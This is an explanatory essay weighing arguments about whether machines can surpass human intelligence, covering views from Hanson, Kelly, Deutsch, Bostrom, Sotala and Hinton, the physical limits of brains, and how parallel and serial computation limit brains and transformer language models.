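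He also assumed in his forecasts that progress would be slow and scattered. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He argued that most innovation consists of many small advances, citing locomotives, whose best performance had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He reasoned that if decades of research had brought the field only halfway, it was unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years. He thought AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, was a large advance but no larger than some in earlier decades. He said his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

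In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson responded to what he called noteworthy progress in AI. He acknowledged that systems with relatively simple designs, trained on very large amounts of data, performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He also thought they showed that a system's overall design substantially influences its performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. In 2014 he had written that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference. He still described AI more capable than individual people as "a long way off", without giving a date. He found nothing in the new systems that made foom more likely, because they had done basically no self-improvement and the best were not much better than the second and third best.

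His observation about self-improvement is out of date, because AI companies now use their own models to help write the code for new ones. His observation about close competition, which matters most to his case against foom, has held up better, since several companies still produce models of similar ability. His estimate of "centuries" could still prove right, because no machine yet does better than people at nearly everything. But the estimate made most sense if people had to improve thousands of modules more or less separately, and many abilities have since improved together within a few years. Even if it does take centuries, that would only delay AI from surpassing human intelligence.

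### No single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence, unlike loudness, can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that AI will produce many kinds of mind that differ from human minds without surpassing them.

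Several dimensions can make a ranking impossible, but they do not always do so. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Recalling facts | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Planning | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Judging people's moods | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 22 | 25 | 34 |

Kelly's point applies to the person and Machine A. Machine A has the higher total, but if planning and judging moods count double, the person wins by 37 to 31. Which of them ranks higher therefore depends on which abilities one values. Machine B, however, beats the person on every row, so it is clearly smarter than the person whatever weight each ability gets.

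Kelly would reply that Machine B cannot exist, because every design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind cannot do each job as well as a specialised one. Machine B does lose to Machine A at arithmetic and recall, but it still beats the person at both, and it can surpass people without surpassing every other machine. Trade-offs also apply only within a given set of resources. A modern smartphone takes better pictures than the first digital cameras and calculates faster than an old pocket calculator because its makers had better components. A data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on as little power as a brain.

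Kelly's better argument is a comparison with physical work. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The same could happen with mental work. But software is much easier to combine than machinery. A crane and a sewing machine cannot be usefully combined, whereas a program can send a sum to a calculator and a chess position to a chess engine, and the user sees one system. Kelly adopts Minsky's description of human minds as societies, so he can hardly object that a collection of specialists is not a mind.

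The more abilities a mind has, the harder it is to surpass at all of them. If a machine had a 99% chance of beating people at each of 100 independent abilities, it would have only about a 37% chance of beating them at all 100. The true chance would probably be higher, because many real abilities draw on the same processes and so are not independent. Even so, a machine could well surpass people at most abilities long before it surpassed them at every one.

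Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be at or near the maximum. People are clearly not at the maximum for arithmetic or storing text, which he lists among the things machines already do better. Nobody knows where the limit is for planning or scientific insight, and his essay offers no evidence that it is near the human level.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also reject the single scale, but they expect much more from AI than Kelly does. They see human intelligence as a property of groups, which makes it unclear what "human scale" means. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe. They think the next big increase in intelligence will come from billions of people working with even more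 AI agents, and that it will resemble the growth of a city more than the rise of one enormous mind.

In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found a similar pattern inside single language models trained to reason in a chain of thought. Training that rewarded only correct answers led the models to write out debates between different points of view, and the models became more accurate when the researchers encouraged this. The result fits the view of the mind as a society, but one network writes all the voices, so a debate in the text does not necessarily reflect separate processes inside the model.

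If intelligence is social, the fair comparison is between a society that includes machines and one that does not. This sets a higher standard for AI, but not an impossible one, and Evans and colleagues themselves assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful.

### Universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch takes almost the opposite view from Kelly, who thinks human minds are highly specialised. Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, who can in time understand anything that has an explanation. He takes the idea from computing. Unlike a pocket calculator, which does one kind of job, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program, so no other computer can solve problems that are beyond it in principle. Deutsch believes that human thought crossed a similar threshold, which other apes never reached. On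 this view, machines can add speed and memory but no new kind of understanding. If a machine found an explanation that baffled everyone, it could only be because the explanation was too long to keep in mind or took too long to follow, and people can deal with both problems by using notes, computers and patience.

Deutsch holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, so a machine with the right program could think as people do. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the argument that such a machine is impossible. Deutsch's case for a threshold beyond which a mind can understand any explanation is less secure. People have explained stars, atoms and genes, none of which their ancestors needed to understand to survive, and this suggests a very general ability. But a species could explain all of that and still be unable to think of certain other explanations,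 and it would have no easy way to notice.

The view also concedes more than it seems to. A person who did one step of arithmetic every second would need about 32,000 years for a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The person could do the calculation in principle, but that doesn't help anyone who needs the answer. If people may use computers, the claim becomes true by definition, because anything a machine solves counts as solved by people with its help. That would include a Go move whose full justification is too long for any player to follow, even if the best reason anyone could give for it is that the program recommends it.

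The benefit of thinking faster depends on the work. Kelly points out that scientists cannot discover how cells age or how to cure cancer by thought alone; they also need experiments. If a medical project takes two years of thought and eight years of trials, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would still need slightly more than eight years. In mathematics, which may not require experiments, the same mind could do a century's work in about five weeks.

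Minds may also differ in more than speed and memory. Suppose that a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers 10 plausible options, so that there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible routes. A mathematician with good enough judgement to narrow each step to two options has only about a million routes to check. Someone without that judgement would have to work about 95 trillion times faster to keep up. Both can find the proof in principle, so both count as universal, but only the mathematician with good judgement will ever find it. This is a difference in the quality of thought, and it comes from selection, which the popular argument puts at the centre of intelligence. Deutsch could answer that good judgement is a kind of knowledge, which people can also acquire. But until they discovered it or learned it from the machine, the machine would be the better mathematician.

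## The case that engineered minds can go further

An engineer might improve more than judgement. If human intelligence consists of many small programs and a way of selecting among them, a designer could try to exceed it by adding programs, improving the existing ones, running them faster or selecting among them better. Evolution could make the same kinds of changes, but only in brains that were made of living cells, fit inside a skull and ran on the food the animal could find. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, concludes that the human level is an accident of limits such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal, rather than a natural plateau.

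These improvements interact. A mind that grows from one million programs to two million has four times as many pairs of programs to consider. Unless it also gets better at selecting among them, it may just become more distractible. Extra speed avoids this problem because a faster version of the same mind has no more options to sort through.

### Limits on biological brains

The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy a resting person burns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Communication uses four fifths of the energy in the cortex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that other great apes, which spend up to eight hours a day looking for food, cannot eat enough to support more than 20 to 40 billion neurons. She thinks humans could support 86 billion only because cooking let them get more calories from the same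 food.

Faster nerves would also need more energy. Doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. If the same relation holds at larger widths, doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide that uses four times as much energy. Thinner axons would save energy and space, but they are unreliable. Axons produce spikes using ion channels, tiny gates that heat can open at random. At a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, an axon has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

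Growing larger also does not necessarily make a brain smarter. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no smarter. As brains get larger, each neuron can connect to a smaller share of the others, so large brains group neurons with similar functions into modules and keep few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this division as a way of coping with the wiring problem, not as a sign of greater intelligence. If Changizi is right, some of the brain's many small programs exist because long connections use a lot of resources, and a machine whose connections use fewer might not need to divide its work in the same way.

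Chips face a similar trade-off, since very small transistors also become unreliable. But engineers can change the material or start with a new design, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists. The evidence suggests that brains built from neurons may be close to a limit, but that limit need not apply to intelligence in general.

### Speed and size

In the passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) divides a similar set into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps such as faulty rules of thumb. Apart from those handicaps, the two lists correspond as follows.

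| Advantage | Bostrom's items | Sotala's category |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed of computing elements | Hardware |
| Size | Internal communication speed; number of elements; reliability, lifespan and sensors | Hardware |
| Memory | Storage capacity | Hardware |
| Copying | Duplicability; goal coordination | Co-operation |
| Sharing what is learned | Memory sharing | Co-operation |
| Editing | Editability | Self-improvement |
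| New modules | New modules, senses and algorithms | Self-improvement |

Sotala points out that a mind running just 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. Transistors are faster than neurons by far more than 10%. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the possibility that one neural operation takes a thousand transistor operations. Even then, a chip whose transistors switched two billion times a second could perform two million neural operations in sequence each second, while a fast neuron performs about a hundred.

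Current systems are faster than people, but by far less than the resulting factor of 20,000. The A100 chip described earlier writes 50 word pieces a second, each roughly four characters long, which is about 20 times as fast as an expert typist. Sotala notes that extra processors could let a mind take more into account at once, even where they don't make it faster.

Signal speed also limits a system's size. In Bostrom's example, the parts must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, so the system's diameter *d* can be at most the distance a signal travels in five milliseconds. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of π*d*<sup>3</sup>/6.

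| Signal speed | Greatest diameter | Greatest volume |
|---|---|---|
| 120 metres a second (fast axon) | 0.6 metres | 0.11 cubic metres |
| 70% of the speed of light | 1,050 kilometres | 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres |
| Speed of light | 1,500 kilometres | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic metres |

Bostrom's published figure for the size of a machine, which he compares to a dwarf planet, assumes that signals travel at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, the volume would be almost three times as large.

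The example is less favourable to machines than it looks. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, and the limit for a fast axon is about 80 times that. Signal delay would not have stopped the brain from growing if all its axons were that fast, but most are slower, and speeding them up takes energy. Ten milliseconds is also a very long time for a computer. A neuron firing 200 times a second goes through two intervals between spikes in that time, while a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 20 million cycles. If a machine's parts had to exchange a message and a reply within two of those cycles, the machine could be at most 15 centimetres across, about the width of a brain.

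A machine as large as a dwarf planet therefore cannot keep all its parts working together at full speed. But a machine can be far larger than a brain without having longer signal delays between its parts. A signal in optical fibre crosses a data centre 500 metres wide in about 2.5 microseconds.

### Memory

Bostrom expects machines to have larger working memories than people, which might let them grasp at once relationships that people have to work through step by step. He also cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits (125 megabytes), less than a cheap phone can store. That estimate comes from how quickly people learn and forget in experiments, so it measures what they demonstrably remember, not what the brain could store. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored one bit, the total would be 100,000 times larger.

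AI and people are easier to compare on breadth of knowledge. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words, and developers train large language models on several trillion. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has said that such models know a thousand times as much as a person, according to MIT Sloan. He didn't say how to measure that, but no person could answer questions on nearly as many subjects as these models can.

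In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton says that the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, and still know far more, which suggests that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. They may store more knowledge per connection, but they train on trillions of words, while children learn to speak after hearing millions. The brain also uses its connections for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so a test of factual knowledge doesn't measure everything they store. Machines have surpassed individual people in breadth of memory, but they still learn less than people do from a few examples.

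### Copying and shared learning

It takes nine months of pregnancy and two or three decades of upbringing and education to produce a human worker. Sotala cites 2010 figures of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to 18 in the United States. Children also inherit none of their parents' memories, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can quickly copy a finished program along with everything it has learned.

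Copying can also prevent fatigue. Sotala describes a proposal for uploads, hypothetical minds transferred from human brains to computers. Operators could save an upload when it was rested and restore that version whenever it grew tired. Language models already work in much the same way, since a company can start thousands of conversations from the same saved weights. Current systems have realised copying more fully than any other advantage on these lists.

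Bostrom thinks that copies could also co-operate better than people. In a large group, each person benefits from the group's work whether or not they contribute, so some do less than their share. Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with the same goal, would not have this problem. But programs with the same design do not necessarily have the same goal. If a buyer and a seller each ask a copy of the same model to negotiate for them, the copies have opposite instructions.

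Hinton's main argument is that copies of a digital model can learn together. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he contrasts digital computers with analog hardware that exploits the quirks of a particular device. What such a device learns is useless to any other device and is lost when it breaks. A newer device can learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. People have the same limitation, because one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

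Digital copies of a network have the same connections, so a change to a weight has the same effect in each. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies, and one copy is trained on chemistry and the other on law. The first calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the second that it should fall by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. Doing this for every weight lets each copy benefit from data used to train only the other.

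Hinton estimates in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. According to one listener's notes on a lecture, *Hinton*, he puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits and imagines 10,000 copies that each take a different course, after which all of them know every course. Conveying a trillion bits in speech would take ten billion such sentences, or about 3,200 years at the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured for human behaviour.

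These figures exaggerate the difference, because a bit in a weight change is less useful than a bit in a sentence. "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's plans immediately, while many weight changes are tiny or partly cancel out. Averaging also dilutes what each copy has learned. In the example, the chemistry copy computed an increase of 0.04 in the weight, but averaging kept only a quarter of it. With 10,000 copies, a change computed by only one of them would shrink to a ten-thousandth of its size, so the copies usually need many rounds of training to learn each other's material.

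Developers already use this method in training. Many groups of chips each run a copy of a network on different text and combine the resulting weight changes after each step. Hinton told MIT Sloan that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. That is true of copies trained this way, but generally not of models in use, whose weights usually stay fixed. A model that works out how to fix one customer's software can use that knowledge for the rest of the conversation, and some products save notes for later. The other copies learn nothing unless someone gives them the notes or includes the conversation in later training.

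Digital computers can share weights because they can all run exactly the same program. According to the announcement of CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), this requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. The brain's kind of hardware uses less energy.

### Editing and new modules

Better algorithms can speed up a program even more than faster hardware does. Sotala cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind that could improve its own algorithms might make similar gains, although this kind of planning is a precisely defined mathematical problem, unlike most thinking.

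According to Sotala, nearly all of these advantages, including new modules, shared skills and fewer biases, depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify. The exceptions are speed, which requires only better hardware, and copying, which requires only more hardware. Sotala says minds might not be easy to understand and modify because the behaviour of a whole mind may not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts. Intelligence may also have no compact theory behind it and instead consist of many separate tools and tricks, like a Swiss Army knife.

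A mind made of many small programs is easier to improve if the programs are largely independent, because an engineer can replace one without disturbing the others. This was one of Selfridge's reasons for designing Pandemonium the way he did. But if the programs depend heavily on one another, each change may have side effects throughout the mind. And if no common principle underlies them, someone may have to improve thousands of them separately, as Hanson expected.

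Current systems only partly meet Sotala's condition. Developers can change any weight in a language model, which no surgeon can do with synapses, but they do not know what most of the weights contribute. When they train a model further to correct one behaviour, they often change others too.

Sotala suggests a method that requires less understanding. A digital mind could make thousands of modified copies of itself, test them all and delete those that were worse or no better. Developers do something similar when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. The method is only as good as its tests, and a change that raises a test score may cause harm that appears much later. Bostrom's claim that software is easier to experiment on than living brains is well supported, but it does not imply that a machine could redesign itself at will.

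The most ambitious proposal is to give a mind modules that no person has. People see without effort because much of the brain is devoted to vision, but they write programs and plan businesses using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Bostrom argues that a machine with modules built for such work would have a large advantage.

Sotala describes one example, a "codic cortex" proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, even though different light reaches the eye. Similarly, two common programs for calculating the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two) look different but give the same results. One starts at the beginning and keeps adding, while the other finds each number by calling itself to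 find the two before it. A programmer has to work out that the results are the same, but a codic cortex would recognise this immediately.

Nobody has deliberately built such a module. Language models learned to program well by training on large amounts of code and on tasks whose results a computer can check. This gave them much of the expected benefit without anyone having to work out what a codic cortex should contain. The training may or may not have also produced anything like a separate module for code, but the models' progress shows that a machine can acquire a skill for which evolution did not prepare people.

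### From matching to exceeding

A machine that matches a brain does not automatically exceed it. Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, start from a well-known result about neural networks. Roughly, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, which is a rule for turning inputs into outputs without sudden jumps, as closely as one likes. Huang and colleagues treat each neuron and synapse as a function with at most a limited number of jumps and replace it with a small network. They conclude that the assembled network, which they call an AI twin, can approximate any function *f* of the brain to within any chosen error δ:

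|*f* − *f*<sub>AI</sub>| < δ

Even if this proof is correct, it shows only that a machine could match a brain. If a person estimates that a $300,000 house is worth $340,000, and δ is $1,000, the AI twin's estimate must lie between $339,000 and $341,000, so it will be wrong by at least $39,000. A smaller δ would force the twin to repeat the person's mistake more exactly. The theorem also gives no practical way to build the twin, which would have to reproduce 86 billion neurons connected in loops, where small errors can grow.

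Huang and colleagues rely on further factors to get from matching human intelligence to exceeding it: better algorithms, a wider range of sensors, more computing power, new materials, larger numbers of AI agents and faster exchange of knowledge. Bostrom and Sotala list many of the same advantages. These factors may well be enough, but the theorem assigns no probability to any of them, so it cannot support the "probability one" in the paper's title.

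In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, because once the copy is accurate, extra accuracy does not make it more intelligent. To go further, someone would have to speed up the copy, modify it or use it to discover another method. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, since researchers can usually improve a program or a learning process after it first works.

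Chalmers mentions two ways to resist this argument and finds neither very plausible. Human intelligence might be at a peak from which no easy path leads higher, or people might be able to create minds as intelligent as their own but no more so. The limits on axons and energy suggest that the human brain is near a peak for its type of hardware, but they give no reason to expect the same peak in a machine made of different parts. It would also be a strange coincidence if the most intelligent minds people could engineer were exactly as intelligent as people.

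So far, larger networks, more data and better training have produced more capable models. One reason to doubt that this will take them past human intelligence is that language models first learn to predict what people write, and a perfect prediction of human text would include human mistakes. Even then, a single model could combine the knowledge of many specialists and so know about more subjects than any one person. To give better answers than people do, it would need a standard other than imitation. Training on problems with checkable answers provides one, because it can reward a solution that no person has thought of. This kind of training is harder to apply to political judgement or long-term planning, where people may disagree about the right answer or have to wait years to find out.

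## Whether a parallel brain can do what a computer cannot

These advantages presuppose that a computer can do what a brain does. The participant who opened the LessWrong discussion in 2014 doubted this, on the grounds that computers work in series and brains in parallel. The participant may have meant that a serial machine cannot carry out the brain's computation, or only that it would take too long. It is mathematically proven that a serial machine can carry out any digital process that a parallel one can, given enough time and memory. Whether it would take too long depends on the machine and the problem.

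### Taking turns

One processor can imitate any number of parallel ones by doing their work in turn. Suppose a network has a million units, and at each tick of a clock every unit sets its new value from the current values of its neighbours. The processor keeps two lists of values. For each unit in turn, it reads the neighbours' current values from the first list, works out the unit's new value and writes it in the second. When it has finished, the second list replaces the first and the next tick begins.

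The second list is necessary. If two lamps copy each other at every tick, and the first starts on and the second off, they swap states forever when updated in parallel. A processor with only one list would switch the first lamp off to match the second, after which both would stay off. With two lists, the processor gets exactly the same results as the parallel network.

Whether a computer is serial or parallel depends on the level at which one describes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind, gives the example of the VAX, a common computer of the time. Most of its programs were serial, but it could simulate a parallel machine running a parallel program. The VAX's circuits were also active almost everywhere at once, since every use of memory sent pulses through a large part of the hardware.

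Unlike the network in this example, a brain has no common clock, its voltages vary continuously, and its signals are noisy. A simulation can handle the missing clock by dividing time into slices so short that nothing important happens within one. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so slices of a tenth of a millisecond or less might be short enough.

A digital computer stores only a limited number of digits, but it can still represent the brain's continuous values closely enough, because noise prevents the brain from reliably using the finest digits. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations shift it by about one millivolt. A number with 16 binary digits can distinguish 65,536 levels in that range, which makes the rounding error over a thousand times smaller than the noise.

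The noise is easy to add, since a program can include random numbers. It may not be needed for realistic behaviour, because irregular behaviour can arise when several regular processes interact, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out. Small differences may grow, so a simulated brain would soon have different thoughts from the original. But the original's own thoughts would also differ if it lived through the same day twice with different noise. To be as intelligent as the brain, the simulation only has to behave in one of the ways the brain might have behaved.

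All this assumes that a digital computer can approximate every process essential to thought. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that consciousness depends on a process it cannot approximate, but few neuroscientists or physicists agree. If Penrose were right, the obstacle would be unusual physics, not parallelism, because a billion ordinary processors working at once could not carry out the process either.

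### The cost of taking turns

The respondents on LessWrong did not say how long a serial computer would need to simulate the brain. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses required ten operations a second, simulating the brain in real time would take 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A core that performs 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to simulate one second of brain time, and about 274 years to simulate a day. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but on most of them a single core would be far slower than the brain.

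The questioner was therefore right that a machine doing one thing at a time would be a poor substitute for a brain, but the graphics chips that run most of today's AI do many things at once. The Gureckis Lab, a psychology laboratory, still tells students on a course page that modern computers are "fundamentally serial", even if they can run several streams of instructions. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) worry that today's AI is too parallel. They describe how AI developers moved from networks that read text one word at a time to networks that process all of it at once.

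The questioner also objected that parallel programs give every processor the same operation, while clusters of neurons do different things. But in a neural network, the same operation can do different jobs because each unit has its own weights. In Selfridge's Pandemonium, the demons for R and P did the same arithmetic but looked for different letters. A graphics chip can likewise run thousands of specialised units without a separate program for each.

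### Work and depth

How much extra processors speed up a computation depends on its work and its depth. Work, *W*, is the total number of steps. Depth, *D*, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so *W* = 1,023 and a single processor needs 1,023 steps. With 512 processors, each can add one pair in the first step, which leaves 512 numbers. The next step leaves 256, and after ten steps only the total remains, so *D* = 10. A million processors would still need ten steps.

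In 1974 the computer scientist Richard Brent proved a limit on the time *T* that *p* processors need if they share the work sensibly:

*T* ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*

This is because the steps fall into *D* rounds, with each step depending only on earlier rounds. If a round contains *w* steps, *p* processors can finish it in *w*/*p* units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one unit per round, so less than *D* in total. For the 1,024 numbers and 16 processors, the bound is 1,023/16 + 10, or about 74 units of time, and the actual time is 67. The time can never be less than *W*/*p* or *D*, so the bound is at most twice the best possible time. The bound leaves out the time processors spend sending results to one another, which can be considerable in a large machine.

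Amdahl's law describes the same limit in terms of a whole program. Sotala gives the formula: if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of the work, the program runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a film studio's computer takes 100 minutes to produce an image using one processor. It spends five minutes loading the scene, which only one processor can do, and 95 calculating the image, which many can share, so *f* = 0.95. With 95 processors, the job takes 5 + 1 = 6 minutes, which is about 17 times faster. However many processors the studio buys, the job will take more than five minutes, so the speed-up will stay below 20.

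The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that the part of a problem that processors can share usually grows as people add data, while the serial part stays the same. The studio might use its 95 processors to produce an image with 95 times as many points in the same 100 minutes. One processor would need 9,030 minutes, more than six days, so the speed-up on the larger job is about 90. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up for a fixed problem, because Gustafson let the problem grow and kept the time fixed.

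Some larger problems require more steps that must run in sequence, though. A weather model with a finer grid, for example, usually needs shorter time steps, so it must run more of them one after another. Extra processors also cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the result of the last.

### The hundred-step rule

Bostrom's limit of about a hundred serial steps for anything the brain does in under a second comes from a rule that Chater and Oaksford credit to the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who proposed it in 1982. Computers in the 1980s might need thousands or even millions of instructions to recognise a word or a picture. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) concluded that the brain could not work like a conventional computer, which carries out one instruction at a time, because it would be many orders of magnitude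 too slow.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that the brain does not run programs the way an electronic computer does, but thought this was obvious. They argued that the hundred-step rule concerns the brain's hardware and leaves open what kind of program the mind is, since a program that manipulates symbols by rules can also do many things in parallel. They also doubted that neural firings are always the right steps to count, because neurons interact in other ways and on other time scales.

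The philosopher Ron Mallon adds in lecture notes that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer. Similarly, a neuron firing can count as one step, even though the neuron may combine a thousand inputs before it fires.

These objections weaken the rule as an argument about psychology but leave the limit on depth largely intact. The computation a brain does in half a second involves no long chains of spikes. It is wide and shallow, which is the easiest kind to divide among processors. In the example of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, even a depth of several thousand would add almost nothing to the time in Brent's bound.

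The number of neurons also limits what can be done in parallel. A brain could not keep a separate process for every combination of facts, or avoid every chain of steps by assigning a neuron to each possible answer. Feldman gives the example of a brain with a separate neuron for each possible line between two points on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, so this would take several times as many neurons as the whole brain has.

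Parallelism thus partly makes up for slow parts. In this example, a neuron with 1,000 synapses and a peak rate of 200 spikes a second needs at most 200,000 operations a second, so a core that did two billion operations a second could do the work of 10,000 such neurons in turn. But 10,000 neurons could not finish a chain of two billion dependent steps in a second, because each step would have to wait for a neuron to finish the previous one. Serial hardware can always replace slow parallel hardware if it is fast enough, but adding slow parts often cannot make up for a lack of speed. Bostrom points out in the passage reprinted by AI Impacts that many of the most important algorithms do not divide easily among processors. He thinks many mental tasks could be done far more efficiently if the brain's parallel pattern recognition were combined with fast serial processing.

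### Depth in language models

Language models also have a depth limit, because nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process a whole text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers and uses all of them whether the next word is easy or hard to predict. A longer question increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. A circuit can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed however long the input is, and a number of parts that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If widely believed conjectures hold, the class leaves out some simple tasks, such as deciding whether one point can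 be reached from another on a map of one-way streets.

Another example is the shell game with five cups. Someone hides a ball under one cup and calls out a list of swaps, such as "first and third, second and fifth", and the player has to say where the ball ends up. A transformer that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers, so some lists will be too long for it. If it instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can work out each new position from only the last one and the next swap. The written text serves as memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for every word it writes.

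Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a network gains from different amounts of this intermediate writing:

| Intermediate steps allowed for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | About 10 | At most slightly more; it still cannot solve the map problem |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Any task like the shell game, with a fixed number of possible states |
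| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 for *n*<sup>2</sup> | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of *n* |

Researchers prove the main gains from chain of thought by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each word the transformer writes records one step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate every Turing machine if the chain can be any length, and a Turing machine can run any computer program. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a related result, that a chain of thought lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require more and more layers as the problems grow.

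These proofs show what some setting of the weights could do in a slightly idealised network, but not that training will find that setting. A chain of a million steps would also take about five and a half hours at the 20 milliseconds per word piece calculated earlier for an A100 chip. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

The limit on immediate answers is also less severe than it sounds. In the shell game, two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the cups. A parallel machine can combine 1,024 swaps in pairs into 512 rearrangements, then 256, and reach the final arrangement after ten rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so a network with 96 layers could in principle handle very long lists of swaps. The theorem implies only that any fixed number of layers must eventually fail as the list grows.

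A language model's chain of thought resembles a person doing long division on paper. In both cases, a wide parallel process produces a small result, writes it down, and uses it in the next step. If a model chooses from 100,000 word pieces, each piece it writes can carry at most about 17 bits, far less information than the network computes to produce it.

### When more processors cannot help

Liu and colleagues propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important problems requires more computing steps in series, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and inherently serial otherwise. For a million items, the base-two logarithm is about 20 and its square is 400, so a network solving a parallel problem of that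 size could have far fewer layers than there are items.

Their simplest example is Rule 110, which changes a row of zeros and ones step by step. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. If every cell outside the row counts as 0, the row 00001 turns into 00011, then 00111, 01101 and 11111. Each row is easy to calculate from the one before, and a parallel machine can update all its cells at once. But nobody knows a general way to find a distant row without calculating the rows in between.

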